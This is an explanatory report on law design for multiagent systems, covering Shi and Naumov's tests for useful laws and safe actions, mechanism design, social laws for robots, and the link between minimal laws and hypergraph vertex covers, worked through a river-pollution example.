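# Making Actions Safe by Law: What Rules on Interacting Agents Can Guarantee, and What Their Designer Must Know

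## The problem of making rules for agents one does not control

Law design for multiagent systems is a field on the border between computer science and game theory. It concerns an authority and a group of independent decision-makers, called agents, which may be robots, companies, drivers or computer programs. The authority wants to prevent certain outcomes, so it forbids some of the agents' actions in advance. Each agent then chooses for itself among the remaining actions. What the authority can guarantee depends on how much it knows about the agents, which is usually little.

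*A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (Shi and Naumov, 2025) gives a small example in which three factories, a, b and c, dump the same pollutant into one river. Each must dump once in every three-day cycle. The river can absorb two dumpings a day, but a third on the same day kills the fish. The local government wants to keep the fish alive. What can it guarantee just by banning factories from dumping on particular days?

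Suppose the government bars factory a from dumping on day 1, b on day 2 and c on day 3. Then at most two factories may dump on any given day, so the fish survive as long as all three comply. This holds whichever of its two remaining days each factory picks, and for whatever reason, so the government needn't know anything about production schedules or profits. But its figure for the river must be right, and the factories must be able to choose only which day they dump.

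### The river as a game

A game, in the technical sense, consists of a set of agents, the actions open to each, and the outcome of every combination of actions. In the river game, the agents are three factories, a, b and c, and each can dump on day 1, day 2 or day 3. A profile is one action for each agent, such as "a and b on day 1, c on day 3". The game has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 profiles, and the fish die only in the three where all the factories dump on the same day.

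Shi and Naumov write a game as a triple (A, Δ, P). A is the set of agents, Δ gives each agent its set of actions, and P is the set of prohibited profiles, which the authority wants to prevent. A law L is a set of banned actions. If a1 stands for factory a dumping on day 1, and so on, the law described above is L = {a1, b2, c3}.

This triple contains no preferences, because Shi and Naumov deliberately leave the agents' incentives aside. Most game theory includes incentives as payoffs, which are numbers for how good each outcome is for each agent. For example, suppose that dumping on day 3 saves a factory 1 unit of money, and that dead fish cost every factory 5 units in lost goodwill.

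A strategy is an agent's plan for what to do in every situation it may face. If the factories choose once and at the same time, a strategy is just the choice of a day. Over many cycles, it could be "day 3, unless both of the others chose day 3 last time".

A dominant strategy is one that is best for an agent whatever the others do. If dead fish cost the factories nothing, dumping on day 3 would be dominant for all of them, so they would all do it and the fish would die. With the cost at 5, no factory has a dominant strategy, because day 3 is best for a factory unless both of the others choose it, in which case either of the other days is better.

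A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. In the river game with these payoffs, there are six equilibria. In each, exactly two factories dump on day 3, the other dumps on day 1 or day 2, and the fish live. But every factory would rather be one of the two that save money by dumping on day 3, and the game doesn't determine which one dumps earlier. The factories could negotiate. Shi and Naumov grant that a negotiated plan might suit production better than a law would, but they point out that talks can fail because the factories can't communicate or because their interests conflict.

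### Two traditions

The idea of laws for machines developed in work on robots. Shoham and Tennenholtz gave a preliminary report on it in *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1992) and the full argument in *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995). They credit a 1990 technical report by Yoram Moses and Tennenholtz with making the approach explicit. They consider a building or warehouse full of mobile robots, where planned paths cross or one robot carries off an object that another needs.

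Shoham and Tennenholtz thought it unrealistic to deal with this by having a single programmer write the code for all the robots. Their example was a project at Stanford that planned to fill a new building with about 100 robots, which members of the department would program individually, much as they used their own workstations. Robots would also come and go, and nobody wants to reprogram the whole population each time one arrives. Even a programmer with full control would have no guidance on how to handle the interactions.

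The opposite approach is to let everyone program freely and have the robots sort out conflicts as they arise, through a central supervisor or by negotiating with each other. Here the objection is sheer volume. With no constraints in advance, pleas could swamp the supervisor, or the robots might have to negotiate at every step. Shoham and Tennenholtz didn't reject arbitration or negotiation as such; they wanted something that would make both rarely necessary. If every robot keeps to the right of the path, there are no head-on collisions, and no two robots ever need to discuss one. (They went on to design much more elaborate traffic laws for robots on a grid.)

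A law of this kind takes away some of each agent's options, but each agent also benefits from the restrictions on the others. Moses and Tennenholtz, in *Artificial Social Systems*, illustrate the benefit with a road junction. If a waiting vehicle may pull out at any moment, no other driver has a plan that is certain to get across safely. If the law restricts the waiting vehicle, such a plan exists. A law that is too strict, such as a ban on all movement, would also prevent collisions, but the agents could no longer get anything done. Moses and Tennenholtz call the search for a reasonable compromise the "golden mean" problem.

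All of this assumes that the agents obey. That assumption is awkward, because the argument against a single programmer was that many people with their own purposes would be programming the robots. Tennenholtz (1998) later took up this problem himself in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*. He wrote that the theory had been built for systems in which a designer supplies the law and the agents follow it, but that if each agent has a different designer, some laws may be irrational to follow.

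Economists studying rules started instead with agents who want different things. In the 1930s, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that central planning could match the performance of markets, and Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises disagreed. According to *Mechanism Design* (Maskin, 2007), Leonid Hurwicz found the dispute frustrating because even basic terms such as "decentralization" had no definition. Hurwicz supplied definitions in papers published in 1960 and 1972. These papers led to the theory of mechanism design, for which Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson won the 2007 Nobel prize in economics.

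A mechanism is a set of rules, chosen by a designer, that specifies what each agent may do and what follows from the agents' actions, which can include payments. A social choice function f specifies the wanted outcome f(θ) for each possible state θ of the agents' preferences. A mechanism implements f if, for every possible θ, the method used to predict play (equilibrium, for instance) gives f(θ) and nothing else. This definition is along the lines of the one in *Implementation Theory* (Maskin and Sjostrom, 2002).

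In an example from Maskin, an energy authority must pick one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob, and wants one that each of them ranks first or second. Their rankings depend on how much they care about the future, which they know and the authority does not.

| | Alice's ranking | Bob's ranking | Wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil |
| State 2 | nuclear, gas, coal, oil | oil, gas, coal, nuclear | gas |

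Suppose the authority just asks them which state holds, and tosses a coin between oil and gas if they disagree. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she always answers "state 2". Bob prefers oil to gas in both, so he always answers "state 1". The authority ends up tossing the coin every time and is right half the time. Maskin's better mechanism has Alice choose Top or Bottom while Bob chooses Left or Right:

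| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: Top | oil | coal |
| Alice: Bottom | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Left is dominant for Bob, because he prefers oil to coal and nuclear to gas. Alice expects Left and prefers oil to nuclear, so she picks Top and they get oil. In state 2, Bottom is dominant for Alice. Expecting this, Bob picks Right and they get gas. The authority gets the fuel it wants in both states without learning which one holds.

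Maskin remarks that if the authority had known the right fuel from the start, it could simply have passed a law mandating it. Laws and mechanisms are therefore related. Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, divides a mechanism into the strategies open to each player and the physical outcome of each combination of strategies. Legislation can change either part, but not the players' preferences, which belong to the environment. A ban on actions is thus a very simple mechanism that removes some strategies from the lawful set and leaves the outcomes of the rest unchanged.

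### Six things an authority may not know

The authority can be ignorant of what the agents will do in several quite different ways, and a rule that works despite one kind of ignorance may fail under another.

1. The available actions. Whatever the law doesn't ban is allowed, so an action the authority never thought of is lawful. If factory c can also send waste down a storm drain at night, L = {a1, b2, c3} does nothing about it.
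2. Which outcomes are harmful. A dry summer might cut the river's capacity to one dumping a day. The same law lets two factories share a day, so the fish could then die with everyone obeying.
3. The agents' preferences. The government may have no idea what a factory saves by dumping on day 3, or how much it minds about the fish.
4. How the agents choose. Two factories with identical costs can still behave differently, if one tries to predict its neighbours and the other prepares for the worst or goes by habit.
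5. What the agents can perceive. A law against leaving garbage in public places, as Shoham and Tennenholtz observe, assumes that people can recognise both garbage and public places. "Don't dump if two others have dumped today" is no use to a factory that can't see the other outflows.
6. Whether the agents obey. Hurwicz distinguishes the legal game, which the authority wants people to play, from the "true game", which also contains the illegal strategies. An equilibrium of the legal game doesn't enforce itself, since a player with nothing to gain from another lawful move may still gain from an unlawful one.

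Mechanism design treats the third and the last of these as incentive problems. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, describes the two tasks as getting people to share private information honestly and to act obediently when nobody can easily watch them. The social-law tradition mostly sets both aside. *On social constraints for rational agents* (Tennenholtz, 1999) falls between the two approaches, studying agents who are rational and yet obey the designer's laws.

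The phrase "not knowing the agents' strategies" is especially ambiguous. It can mean that the authority doesn't know what the agents want, or that it knows exactly what they want but can't tell how they will choose on that basis.

In the river example, factories with the same preferences can save or kill the fish depending on how they choose their actions. The payoffs are as before (a factory saves 1 by dumping on day 3 and loses 5 if the fish die), and the government knows them exactly. If the factories reach an equilibrium, two of them use day 3, the other stays away, and the fish live. Now suppose that each factory instead chooses the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Tennenholtz considers this rule, called maximin, natural for agents that have to guarantee their users a result. A factory that dumps on day 3 can lose at most 4, because it still saves 1, while one that dumps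 on day 1 or day 2 can lose 5. All three factories therefore dump on day 3 and kill the fish.

This is why a mechanism that can handle unknown preferences may still be fragile. Maskin's energy authority doesn't need to know what Alice and Bob want, but it needs Alice to predict Bob's choice correctly. If in state 1 she wrongly expects him to go Right, she picks Bottom hoping for gas, and both of them get nuclear power, her last choice. Maskin and Sjostrom say that a planner such as the authority isn't free to pick whichever prediction of play suits its purposes. Epistemic game theory, the subject of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), studies how assumptions about players' beliefs and rationality affect what they choose.

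Dominant strategies would remove most of the worry. An agent with a dominant strategy has an option that is best for it whatever the others do, so the designer has to assume only that the agent takes that option. But the results on dominant strategies are mostly negative. Maskin and Sjostrom cite the best-known one, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s. If voters may rank the candidates in any order and at least three candidates can win, the only voting rule that makes honesty a dominant strategy is dictatorship by one voter.

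A ban can work despite both kinds of ignorance. The law on the river protects the fish whether the factories play an equilibrium, act cautiously or choose at random, provided they obey and the government has specified the actions and the harm correctly. But a fixed ban can't deliver oil in one state and gas in the other, because the right outcome there depends on what Alice and Bob want. Bans work best against harms like dead fish, which an authority can specify in advance without asking the agents about their preferences.

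## When a law makes an action safe

In a game with 27 profiles, only three of them bad, it is easy to check by hand whether a law protects the fish. Shi and Naumov prove tests that check this kind of protection in any game with finitely many agents and actions. In their model, all agents choose once and at the same time, and an outcome is the profile of actions they choose. The set P of prohibited profiles can be any set of profiles, even one that doesn't follow from a simple rule such as "no more than two dumpings a day".

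Suppose that everyone obeys a law L. Each agent then picks from its lawful actions, meaning its original actions minus those in L. What remains is the law-imposed game. It has the same agents, their lawful actions, and whichever prohibited profiles they can still produce with lawful actions alone. If there are no such profiles, L is a useful law. (An older meaning of "useful" is more demanding, and comes up below.)

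### Three tests

**A law is useful if and only if every prohibited profile contains a banned action.** A profile is lawful when it contains no banned action. If every prohibited profile contains a banned action, none of them is lawful, so agents who obey the law can't produce one. If some prohibited profile contains no banned action, the agents can produce it while obeying the law, so the law isn't useful.

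A useful law prevents the harm whatever lawful actions the agents choose. A safe action lets a single agent rule out every prohibited outcome, whatever the others do or, under a law, whatever they lawfully do. "Safe" refers to the harm that the authority wants to prevent, which may not be a harm to the agent. Suppose a bridge collapses whenever a lorry drives onto it. Taking the main road instead is a safe action for the lorry driver because it prevents the collapse. It isn't a safe action for a car driver, who would survive but can't keep the lorry off the bridge.

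**A lawful action x is safe for an agent if and only if every prohibited profile in which that agent takes x contains a banned action.** Once the agent has chosen x and the others obey the law, the only profiles that can occur are those in which the agent takes x and nobody takes a banned action. So x is safe exactly when none of these profiles is prohibited. Since x is lawful, the banned action in each prohibited profile must be one that another agent takes. A law can therefore make an unsafe action safe only by banning actions of the other agents.

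Shoham and Tennenholtz built much the same idea into their description of actions in 1995. An action's predicted results depend on the law in force as well as on the action, and a stricter law can rule out some of these results but cannot add any. For example, if nothing is known about the other cars at a junction, a left turn can end in a completed turn or a collision, but good traffic rules leave only the completed turn.

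Shi and Naumov call an action "safable" if some law could make it safe. An action x is safable if and only if no prohibited profile has every agent taking x, which is a surprisingly weak condition.

Suppose P contains the profile in which everyone takes x. Then no law can make x a safe lawful action, because a law that bans x makes it unlawful, and a law that permits x permits everyone to take it together. Now suppose P doesn't contain that profile, and consider an agent who has x available. Every prohibited profile in which this agent takes x contains at least one action other than x. A law that bans all those other actions leaves x lawful and rules out every one of these profiles, so x is safe.

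In the river game, a1 and b1 are different actions, so no profile consists of one action alone, and each action has a law that makes it safe. For a3 (factory a dumping on day 3), the proof gives the law {b3, c3}, though banning either b3 or c3 alone would be enough.

### Three laws for the river

Shi and Naumov compare several laws for the factories. L1 is the law from the start of this report. L0 is stricter and gives every factory a fixed day, while L2 drops the ban on factory c.

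| Law | Banned actions | Lawful profiles | Lawful profiles that kill the fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | none | 27 | 3 |
| L0 | a1, a2, b2, b3, c1, c3 | 1 | 0 |
| L1 | a1, b2, c3 | 8 | 0 |
| L2 | a1, b2 | 12 | 1 |

The prohibited profiles are (a1, b1, c1), (a2, b2, c2) and (a3, b3, c3). L1 bans one action in each of them and L0 bans two, so both laws are useful. L2 isn't useful because it bans nothing in (a3, b3, c3), so all three factories may dump on day 3 without breaking the law.

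L2 does give the factories safe actions, which none of them has without a law. Factory c can dump on day 1, because a may not, or on day 2, because b may not. Shi and Naumov mention only factory c here, but by their own test the other two have a safe action each: day 2 for a and day 1 for b. Under L2, then, any one of the factories can save the fish without the others' help, provided that they obey the law. Whether any of them will choose to do so is another matter. (Laws of this kind are the basis of Shi and Naumov's "gap-free" laws, under which someone is always responsible if the harm occurs.)

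L1 protects the fish whichever lawful days the factories choose, because the test for a useful law covers every prohibited profile. Even a factory trying to kill the fish must pick one of its two lawful days, and all eight combinations of lawful days are harmless. The authority can therefore leave preferences and strategies out of the calculation.

Repetition doesn't change this, however elaborate the factories' plans become, because their choices in each cycle still form one of the same eight profiles. This argument assumes that the river recovers between cycles. If the pollutant builds up, the authority has to prohibit sequences of profiles, and the one-shot model is no longer enough.

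### What the designer can afford to get wrong

Mistakes about the factories' motives don't matter under L1. Mistakes about the game itself can, and the tests show which of them are dangerous.

The authority can safely overestimate the harm. Suppose its list of prohibited profiles contains all the harmful ones and some harmless ones too. A useful law for this longer list bans at least one action in every profile on it, and so in every harmful profile. Any action that passes the test for safety with the longer list also passes with the correct one. However, the authority may ban more than it has to and overlook some safe actions.

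This makes L0 look better than Shi and Naumov suggest. They present it as unnecessarily strict, which it is for a river that can certainly absorb two dumpings a day. But in a dry summer, when the river can absorb only one a day, 21 of the 27 profiles kill the fish: those in which at least two factories share a day. L0 still protects the fish, because its only lawful profile has the factories on three different days, while six of the eight lawful profiles under L1 kill them. A government that isn't sure how much the river can absorb therefore has a good reason to prefer L0, even if the extra bans turn out to be unnecessary in most years.

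Underestimating the harm is dangerous. If the authority overlooks a harmful profile, the law prevents it only if the profile happens to contain an action that the authority banned for another reason.

Overlooking an action, such as factory c's use of a storm drain, is dangerous too. If c4 stands for using the drain on day 3, the profile (a3, b3, c4) kills the fish, and L1 bans none of the three actions. L1 therefore isn't useful in the game the factories are playing, even though it passed the test in the game the authority wrote down. Overlooking an agent causes the same problem. L1 allows a and c to dump together on day 2, so the fish die if a new factory upstream dumps with them.

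The authority can protect itself against overlooked actions by listing what it permits. For L1 the list would be {a2, a3, b1, b3, c1, c2}, with everything else forbidden, including actions nobody has thought of. This list is equivalent to L1 if the authority knows all the actions, and stronger if it doesn't. Every lawful profile is a combination of listed actions, and the authority has checked all eight combinations, so it needn't know what else the factories could do. Factory c may not use the storm drain, because c4 isn't on the list, and a new factory may not dump at all until the authority adds it. Computer security engineers have long used the same default, refusing access unless some rule grants it.

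Permission lists can block harmless actions, since a factory that invents a safe way of treating its waste can't use it until the authority updates the list. Shi and Naumov start from the legal maxim that whatever isn't forbidden is allowed, which they connect with the liberal view that the rule of law exists to protect individual freedom, but a closed list abandons that maxim. A list can also permit too much if it describes actions too loosely. If "dump on day 1" covers both one tonne of waste and ten, a factory can do something the authority never considered and still be within the list.

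If the authority wrongly believes that an agent has a certain action, the mistake is usually harmless. It makes the test harder to pass, because the test must also cover profiles that can't occur. The mistake matters when that action is the only one the law allows the agent. For example, L0 allows factory a to dump only on day 3. If a's pumps don't run that day, a can't obey L0, and any guarantee that assumes obedience doesn't apply. Under L1, a could still dump on day 2. L1 is therefore more robust than L0 to mistakes about the factories, though less robust to mistakes about the river.

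### Laws that nobody can follow

A law that bans every action is useful, because every prohibited profile then contains a banned action, and the law-imposed game has no profiles at all. Shi and Naumov accept this result and use it as a starting point for designing a law from scratch. An authority can begin by banning everything and then remove bans as long as the law stays useful.

Less extreme laws can have the same defect. The law {a1, a2, a3} is useful in the river game, because factory a dumps in all three prohibited profiles. It has three bans, as many as L1, and removing any of them would make it useless. But factory a has to dump once every cycle, and this law leaves it no day to do so. Shi and Naumov measure strictness by counting bans, which doesn't distinguish this law from L1.

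The condition for making an action safe has a similar loophole. Suppose factory a can also dump mercury, which kills the fish whatever b and c do. No prohibited profile consists of this action alone, so the condition implies that some law makes it safe. That law bans everything b and c can do. This leaves no lawful profiles, and therefore none in which the mercury kills the fish, so dumping it counts as safe.

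One repair is to require that a law leave every agent at least one lawful action. If no two agents share an action, as in the river game, an authority can then make an action safe if and only if it appears in at least one harmless profile. Given such a profile, the authority can ban all of the other agents' actions that are not in it. Conversely, if an action is safe and every agent has a lawful action, then the safe action appears in some lawful profile, which must be harmless. Dumping mercury appears in no harmless profile, so the condition correctly excludes it.

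Other definitions in the field include some protection of this kind. In *Conservative Social Laws*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge study systems that move from state to state, and they require a law to leave a lawful next step in every state the system can reach. They call this a "reasonableness constraint". It rules out banning everything, but a law that allows the agents only to stand still could satisfy it.

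Shoham and Tennenholtz require much more of a law. They designate certain states as "focal", such as the places where a robot may have a job to do. They call a law useful if an agent in any focal state has a lawful plan that is certain to take it to any other, whatever the other agents lawfully do. A ban on all movement fails this test. By their standard, a law must let agents reach their goals as well as prevent harm, so the designer needs to know what those goals might be.

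Shi and Naumov answer that the extreme cases are rare in practice, because every agent usually has some default action that avoids the harm, and a law that permits only the defaults is useful. That seems right for a driver who can stay parked, but less obviously right for a factory that must dump its waste on one day or another.

### Laws that treat everyone alike

In the river game, the authority can ban factory a from dumping on day 1 and still let b and c do it, but only because a1, b1 and c1 are separate actions. The model also allows agents to share actions. Since a law is a set of actions, banning a shared action bans it for everyone who has it. Shi and Naumov regard this as a kind of fairness built into the model.

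Sometimes no good law is possible. In an example based on the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and the prohibited outcomes are those in which they choose the same side. The profile (heads, heads) contains only one action, so a useful law must ban heads. By the same argument, it must also ban tails, which leaves neither player any action.

The river example has the same structure. If the factories share the three actions "dump on day 1", "dump on day 2" and "dump on day 3", each prohibited profile again contains just one action. A useful law therefore has to ban dumping on all three days. When harm comes from everyone doing the same thing, a law that treats everyone alike can prevent it only by banning that thing.

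Sometimes equal treatment only makes a law stricter than it needs to be. In the example of the lorry and the car, "take the bridge" is a shared action, and the lorry brings the bridge down even when the car is on it too. A useful law must therefore close the bridge to both, although the car does no damage.

Giving each agent's actions separate names solves these problems. In matching pennies, the authority can then ban heads for one player and tails for the other. More generally, it can choose any harmless profile and restrict each agent to its action in that profile. Shi and Naumov compare this to traffic lights, which stop north–south traffic while east–west traffic goes, and acknowledge that it sacrifices symmetry. Traffic lights at least alternate which direction must stop, whereas a fixed law on matching pennies always assigns heads to the same player.

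One rule for everybody can still separate the agents if it depends on circumstances. Shoham and Tennenholtz assume, for simplicity, that the same constraints apply to all agents. But each constraint bans an action only in states where a given condition holds, so two robots in different places can have different lawful moves under the same law.

Fernandez, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments*, give a neat example on a grid of two squares by two. A blue agent starts in the northwest corner and earns 1 if it reaches the southeast. A red agent starts in the southeast and earns 1 if it reaches the northwest. At every step they can move north, south, east or west, and if they meet they are stuck with 0. A law that lets agents move only clockwise applies to both of them equally, and both arrive. Blue goes round by the northeast corner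 while red goes round by the southwest. The agents' different starting points do the work that separate names do on the river. (The law also relies on both of them moving. If blue could lawfully wait in its corner, red would run into it after two steps.)

### Safe actions and cautious strategies

Without the clockwise law, neither agent on the grid can be sure of earning anything, because the other might always collide with it. Each agent's maximin value, the highest payoff it can guarantee itself, is therefore 0. The law raises it to 1. A maximin strategy is easy to confuse with a safe action because both come with a guarantee that doesn't depend on predicting what the other agents will do.

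A safe action guarantees that a prohibited outcome won't occur, and finding one requires knowing only the law and the list of prohibited profiles. To find a maximin strategy, which guarantees the agent at least a certain payoff, one must know the agent's own payoffs.

The river example shows how much they can differ. Suppose that dumping on day 3 saves a factory 1 and that dead fish cost every factory 5. Without a law, as the previous section showed, cautious factories all dump on day 3 and the fish die. Under L2, every factory has a safe day, on which the worst it can get is 0. Dumping on day 3 could still leave it with −4, so cautious factories choose their safe days and the fish live.

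Suppose the saving from dumping on day 3 rises to 6. The same days are as safe as before, because the river and the law haven't changed. But the worst payoff from dumping on day 3 is now 6 − 5 = 1, which is better than 0, so cautious factories all dump that day, as the law allows, and kill the fish. An authority that relies on L2 and the factories' caution therefore has to know their payoffs. With L1 it doesn't, since the fish survive whatever the payoffs are.

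Randomising complicates the comparison further, because it can guarantee an agent a better average payoff without ruling out the bad outcome. *Competitive Safety Analysis* (Tennenholtz, 2002) lets agents choose by lottery and looks for the strategy with the best worst-case expected payoff, called a safety-level strategy. In the river game with the original payoffs and no law, a factory following this strategy picks each day with probability 1/3, which improves its worst-case expected payoff from −4 to −4/3. But if all three factories do this, they choose the same day in one cycle out of nine on average, and the fish die.

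An agent can give up very little through such caution. Tennenholtz starts from a game by the game theorist Robert Aumann, in which one player picks a row and the other picks a column. The row player's payoffs are as follows.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | 4 |
| Bottom | 6 | 0 |

Given the column player's payoffs, the only equilibrium has both players choosing each option half the time, which gives the row player an expected payoff of 3. If the column player does something else, the row player's equilibrium strategy can have an expected payoff as low as 2. Choosing Top three-quarters of the time gives an expected payoff of 3 against either column, so the row player can get the equilibrium payoff without relying on the opponent to play the equilibrium.

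Tennenholtz proves that this holds in all games with two players and two actions each, provided that no action dominates another, that an agent's two actions never give it the same payoff against the same choice by the opponent, and that the safety-level strategy mixes both actions. It can fail without the last condition. In one of his examples, the safety-level strategy is a single action that guarantees 50, while the equilibrium gives 52.

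He also studies many agents who send messages over two communication lines, where the agents using a line split its value and the slower line is at least half as good as the faster. As the number of agents grows, an agent can guarantee itself at least 8/9 of its equilibrium payoff. He calls a strategy with this kind of bound a competitive safety strategy. He argues for using such strategies because machines fail and an agent's designer should assume as little as possible about other people's rationality. Shi and Naumov's authority is similarly cautious, but it guards against losses to the public.

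The designer needs to know much more if a law is supposed to secure the agents a good payoff as well as prevent a harm. To measure how well a law does this, Fernandez and colleagues first work out what each agent could earn if the others followed a default, such as standing still. They then suppose that every agent plans as if the others will follow the default, and call the system α-robust if each agent still earns at least a fraction α of that amount. To compute α, the designer solves every agent's planning problem and finds, for each agent, the combination of individually optimal plans that leaves it worst off. The designer must therefore know the rewards of all the agents, and the guarantee covers only agents who plan in this way. A spiteful or confused agent can push the others below the bound without breaking the law, whereas under L1 it could not harm the fish without breaking the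 law.

On larger grids of two rows, robustness was low when two agents had to swap opposite corners, because each had many equally good routes and some of these led to collisions. A law requiring clockwise movement raised α to 1, as long as every move succeeded. If agents sometimes slipped into the wrong square, perfect robustness was impossible. In a version where only fast moves could slip, a second law required slow moves, which prevented slips but carried a higher penalty per step. For agents passing in opposite lanes, the slow law was worth this penalty whenever fast moves were unreliable. For agents swapping corners under the clockwise law, it improved results on short grids but worsened them on long ones.

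## Finding the least restrictive law

In a normal year, L0 keeps the fish alive with six bans and L1 with only three. Each ban stops a factory from dumping on a day when it might have wanted to, so Shi and Naumov look for useful laws with as few bans as possible.

Their reasons come from political philosophy. They cite Friedrich Hayek and Joseph Raz, who held that the rule of law protects individual freedom, and Robert Nozick, who argued in 1974 that any state more extensive than the minimal one violates people's rights. Nozick was asking what a state may do at all, so his argument supports a general preference for fewer restrictions better than it supports counting banned actions. Shi and Naumov also hold that laws should be stable, so they prefer loosening an existing law to writing a new one, because everything the old law permitted stays permitted.

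An engineer has other reasons to prefer a less restrictive law. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, point out that agents' goals and abilities change in ways a designer can't foresee. A law without unnecessary bans gives the agents more room to adapt before anyone has to redesign it, and it may be easier to enforce. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz add that where flexibility matters little, a designer may be right to leave the agents hardly any choice.

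### Minimal and minimum laws

A useful law is minimal if dropping any of its bans would make it no longer useful. It is minimum if no useful law has fewer bans. Every minimum law is minimal, but a minimal law can have many more bans than a minimum one.

Suppose a warehouse has a crane, which can swing across the floor or stay parked, and a forklift, which can drive down one of five aisles or stay parked. If the crane swings, it hits the forklift in any aisle. Banning the swing is a useful law with one ban. Banning the forklift from all five aisles is also useful, and it is minimal, because the crane could hit the forklift in any reopened aisle. An authority that starts with the forklift law and only removes bans will never find the shorter law.

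The number of bans also depends on how the authority describes the actions. If it lists ten swing speeds as separate actions, the crane law needs ten bans and the forklift law becomes the minimum, although nothing in the warehouse has changed. Shi and Naumov note that the authority could give each action a weight and minimise the total weight of the banned actions, using much the same algorithms. But it would then have to know how much each action matters and to whom.

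In the river game, a minimal law bans exactly one action from each of the three prohibited profiles. There are 27 such laws, all with three bans. Six of them bar each factory from one day and leave eight lawful profiles, as L1 does. Another 18 bar one factory from two days and another from one, which leaves six lawful profiles. The last three bar a single factory from every day, leaving that factory no lawful action.

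With more factories, minimising the number of bans favours laws that some factory cannot obey. Take 30 factories and a river that can absorb 20 dumpings a day. The minimum useful law has three bans, which bar one factory from dumping on any of the three days. Every profile includes an action by that factory, so every profile contains a banned action. If every factory must keep at least one lawful day, the authority needs 30 bans, because it has to bar at least ten factories from each day. It can spread these fairly by barring each factory from one day. Minimising bans is therefore a sensible aim only if the law must also leave every agent a lawful action. Shi and Naumov's preference for loosening existing laws helps here, because if the existing law leaves every agent a lawful action, so does any looser version.

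Even then, minimality has a drawback. Every ban in a minimal law blocks some prohibited profile that contains no other banned action. So if no two agents share an action, one agent can cause the harm by breaking the law while all the others obey. Under L1, the fish can die if factory a alone breaks the law by dumping on day 1. Under L0, any one factory can dump on the wrong day without killing the fish, because at most two factories will dump that day.

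### Simple laws and small changes

Fitoussi and Tennenholtz study systems that change over time. They use "useful" in Shoham and Tennenholtz's demanding sense, which includes letting agents reach their goals. In one example, robots share a ring of stations. At every step, a robot can move clockwise, move counterclockwise or stay put, and robots collide if they are at the same station. Each robot can see whether the two stations on either side of it are occupied.

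A law that makes every robot always move clockwise prevents collisions and gets each robot to any station within a lap, but it leaves the robots no choice. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz propose a looser law, which they prove is minimal. Under this law, a robot may not stay put if another robot is directly behind it, and it may move back only if the two stations behind it are free.

But the robots can follow it only if they can see behind them. Similarly, a rule that allows overtaking when nothing is coming the other way requires drivers to see far enough ahead. At night, with bad headlamps, a complete ban might be better. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz therefore propose a second criterion, simplicity, which concerns how many situations an agent must tell apart to obey.

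We can compare the simplicity of two laws by grouping the states in which each law permits the same actions. One law is simpler than another if its groups can be made by merging some of the other law's groups. The clockwise law has one group. The minimal law has three, because the actions it permits depend on whether there is a robot directly behind, a robot two stations behind, or neither. A useful law is simple if no useful law is simpler. Simple laws require less sensing, and they are usually quicker to learn and shorter to write down.

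On the ring, no useful law is both simple and minimal. Any law with more than one group can be merged into the clockwise law, and the clockwise law can be relaxed for robots with nobody near them. But Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prove that one traffic law for a square grid is both. Under it, robots move right along the bottom row, left along the top row, down the left edge, and up the column next to that edge. Everywhere else they may move up or left. Each robot needs to know only its own position. Robots away from the bottom row and the left edge can't collide, because every step takes them one unit further from the bottom right corner and no two are ever at the same distance from it.

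Relaxing a law can also hurt the agents, because a plan that was certain to work may stop working once others have more freedom. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz therefore define a more cautious version of minimality, which counts a relaxation as an improvement only if every plan that already worked still works.

Ågotnes and colleagues look instead for the law that changes least. They expect that a law closer to the status quo will be easier to introduce and that people will accept it more readily. Their simplest measure counts how many moves between states a law forbids, giving trivial and important moves the same weight. In their example, a laptop circulates among an administrator, a director and three teachers. Forbidding the administrator to hand it to one of the teachers counts as a change, even though the teachers can pass it among themselves and the authority doesn't care which of them has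 it. Another measure starts with a list of features worth keeping, such as being able to get the laptop back to the administrator, and counts how many a law removes.

### Laws as vertex covers

Finding a useful law with few bans amounts to the well-known problem of finding a small vertex cover in a hypergraph. A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges that each join two of them. In a hypergraph, an edge can join any number of vertices. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one from every edge.

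Shi and Naumov treat each action as a vertex and each prohibited profile as an edge that joins the actions in it. A law is then a set of vertices, and by the test for useful laws, it is useful if and only if it is a vertex cover. Minimal laws correspond to minimal covers and minimum laws to minimum covers.

The river game has nine vertices, from a1 to c3, and three edges: {a1, b1, c1}, {a2, b2, c2} and {a3, b3, c3}. No two edges share a vertex, so any cover needs at least three vertices. L1 has exactly three, so it is a minimum law.

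A crude method that works on any hypergraph is to go through the edges one by one and choose all the vertices of any edge that doesn't yet contain a chosen vertex. In the river example, this chooses all nine actions, three times as many as necessary, and bans all dumping.

With three agents, the method can't do worse than that. It chooses an edge's vertices only if none of them has already been chosen, so the edges it uses never overlap. Any cover must therefore include a different vertex for each of these edges. If there are m such edges and n agents, every cover has at least m vertices and the method chooses at most nm, so its law has at most n times as many bans as necessary.

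An authority can then improve the result by dropping bans one at a time, as long as every prohibited profile still contains a banned action. If it goes through the nine bans in alphabetical order, it drops a1, a2, a3, b1, b2 and b3, which leaves {c1, c2, c3}. This is a minimum law, but factory c can't obey it. If the authority starts from L0 instead, the same procedure gives {b2, c1, c3}. This law leaves every factory a lawful day, because L0 already did.

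### How hard it is to find a minimum law

If the authority has a complete list of the prohibited profiles, it can check whether a law is useful by looking for a banned action in each profile. A useful law is minimal if each banned action appears in some prohibited profile that contains no other banned action, which the authority can check from the same list. Both checks take polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the listed game.

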